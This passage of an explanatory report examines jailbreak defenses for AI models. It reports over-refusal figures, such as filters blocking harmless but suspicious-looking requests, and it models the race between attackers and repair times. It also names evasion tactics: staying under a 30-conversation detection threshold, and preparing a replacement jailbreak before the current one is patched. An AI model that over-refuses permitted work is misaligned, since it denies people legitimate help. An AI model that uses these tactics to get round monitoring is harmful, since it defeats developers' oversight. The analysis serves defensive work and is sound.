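A model can learn to stop an attack by refusing anything that looks like it. Including harmless examples in the same style in the training data helps prevent this. When Qi and colleagues removed those examples, the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that their filter allowed fell from 80% to 25%. For ordinary questions about the physical world, the share fell from 99% to 58%. Even when trained with the harmless examples, the filter blocked one in five of the harmless but suspicious-looking requests, which would be a serious problem for people whose work involves sensitive subjects.

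Sangfor's results show that retraining can also reduce false blocks. Its original filter blocked 67% of the harmless requests in a role-play test, and an update cut this to 1.7%. Over the six updates, most of the filter's scores on six general safety tests rose slightly, and none fell much.

Training can make a model worse in ways that refusal rates don't measure. OpenAI's trained version of GPT-5 Mini did well on tests for needless refusals, but its score on a measure of user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40, and its win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66%. The researchers call these regressions slight, but they could add up if a developer repeated the training many times.

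How much harm a false block does also depends on the product. Ziegler and colleagues' filter rejected about a quarter of harmless story continuations both before and after adversarial training. This hardly affected story quality, because the program could generate another continuation. A chat user whose request is blocked, however, may get no answer.

### The race in hours

Whether repairs keep up depends on how long an attacker takes to find a technique, how long the developer takes to notice it, how long the repair takes, and how much the repair slows the next search. Sangfor's 16 to 24 hours covers only the repair. Staff must first notice the threat, and the system's automatic detector alerts them only after it finds at least 30 similar conversations, so an attacker who stops after five successes might never trigger it.

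Suppose one attacker always has to start a new search after each repair. The share of time during which they have a working technique is:

**(detection + repair) ÷ (search + detection + repair)**

The first row of the table uses the seven hours that the UK institute's experts needed for one system and a repair time within the range of Sangfor's old process. The detection times are hypothetical.

| Search, in hours | Detection, in hours | Repair, in hours | Share of time with a working technique |
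|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 24 | 65 | 93% |
| 7 | 24 | 16 | 85% |
| 7 | 2 | 16 | 72% |
| 14 | 24 | 16 | 74% |
| 35 | 24 | 16 | 53% |
| 70 | 24 | 16 | 36% |

Cutting the repair time from 65 hours to 16 helps only a little when the attacker finds the next technique in seven hours. Doubling the search time, as training the model did for Ziegler and colleagues' contractors, would help slightly more. If the search took five times as long, roughly matching the rise in attempts per break in OpenAI's test, the attacker would still have a working technique about half the time.

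A patient attacker could do better by looking for the next technique while the current one still works. In every row except the last, the attacker would always have a replacement ready before the repair arrived. The developer could prevent this only if the repair also blocked the replacement, so it matters a lot whether repairs cover related attacks.

Fast repair is most useful against people who copy jailbreaks from others. If detection and repair together take 40 hours, someone who tries a published jailbreak 48 hours after its first use will find it no longer works. They would have to search for a new one or wait for someone else to share one.
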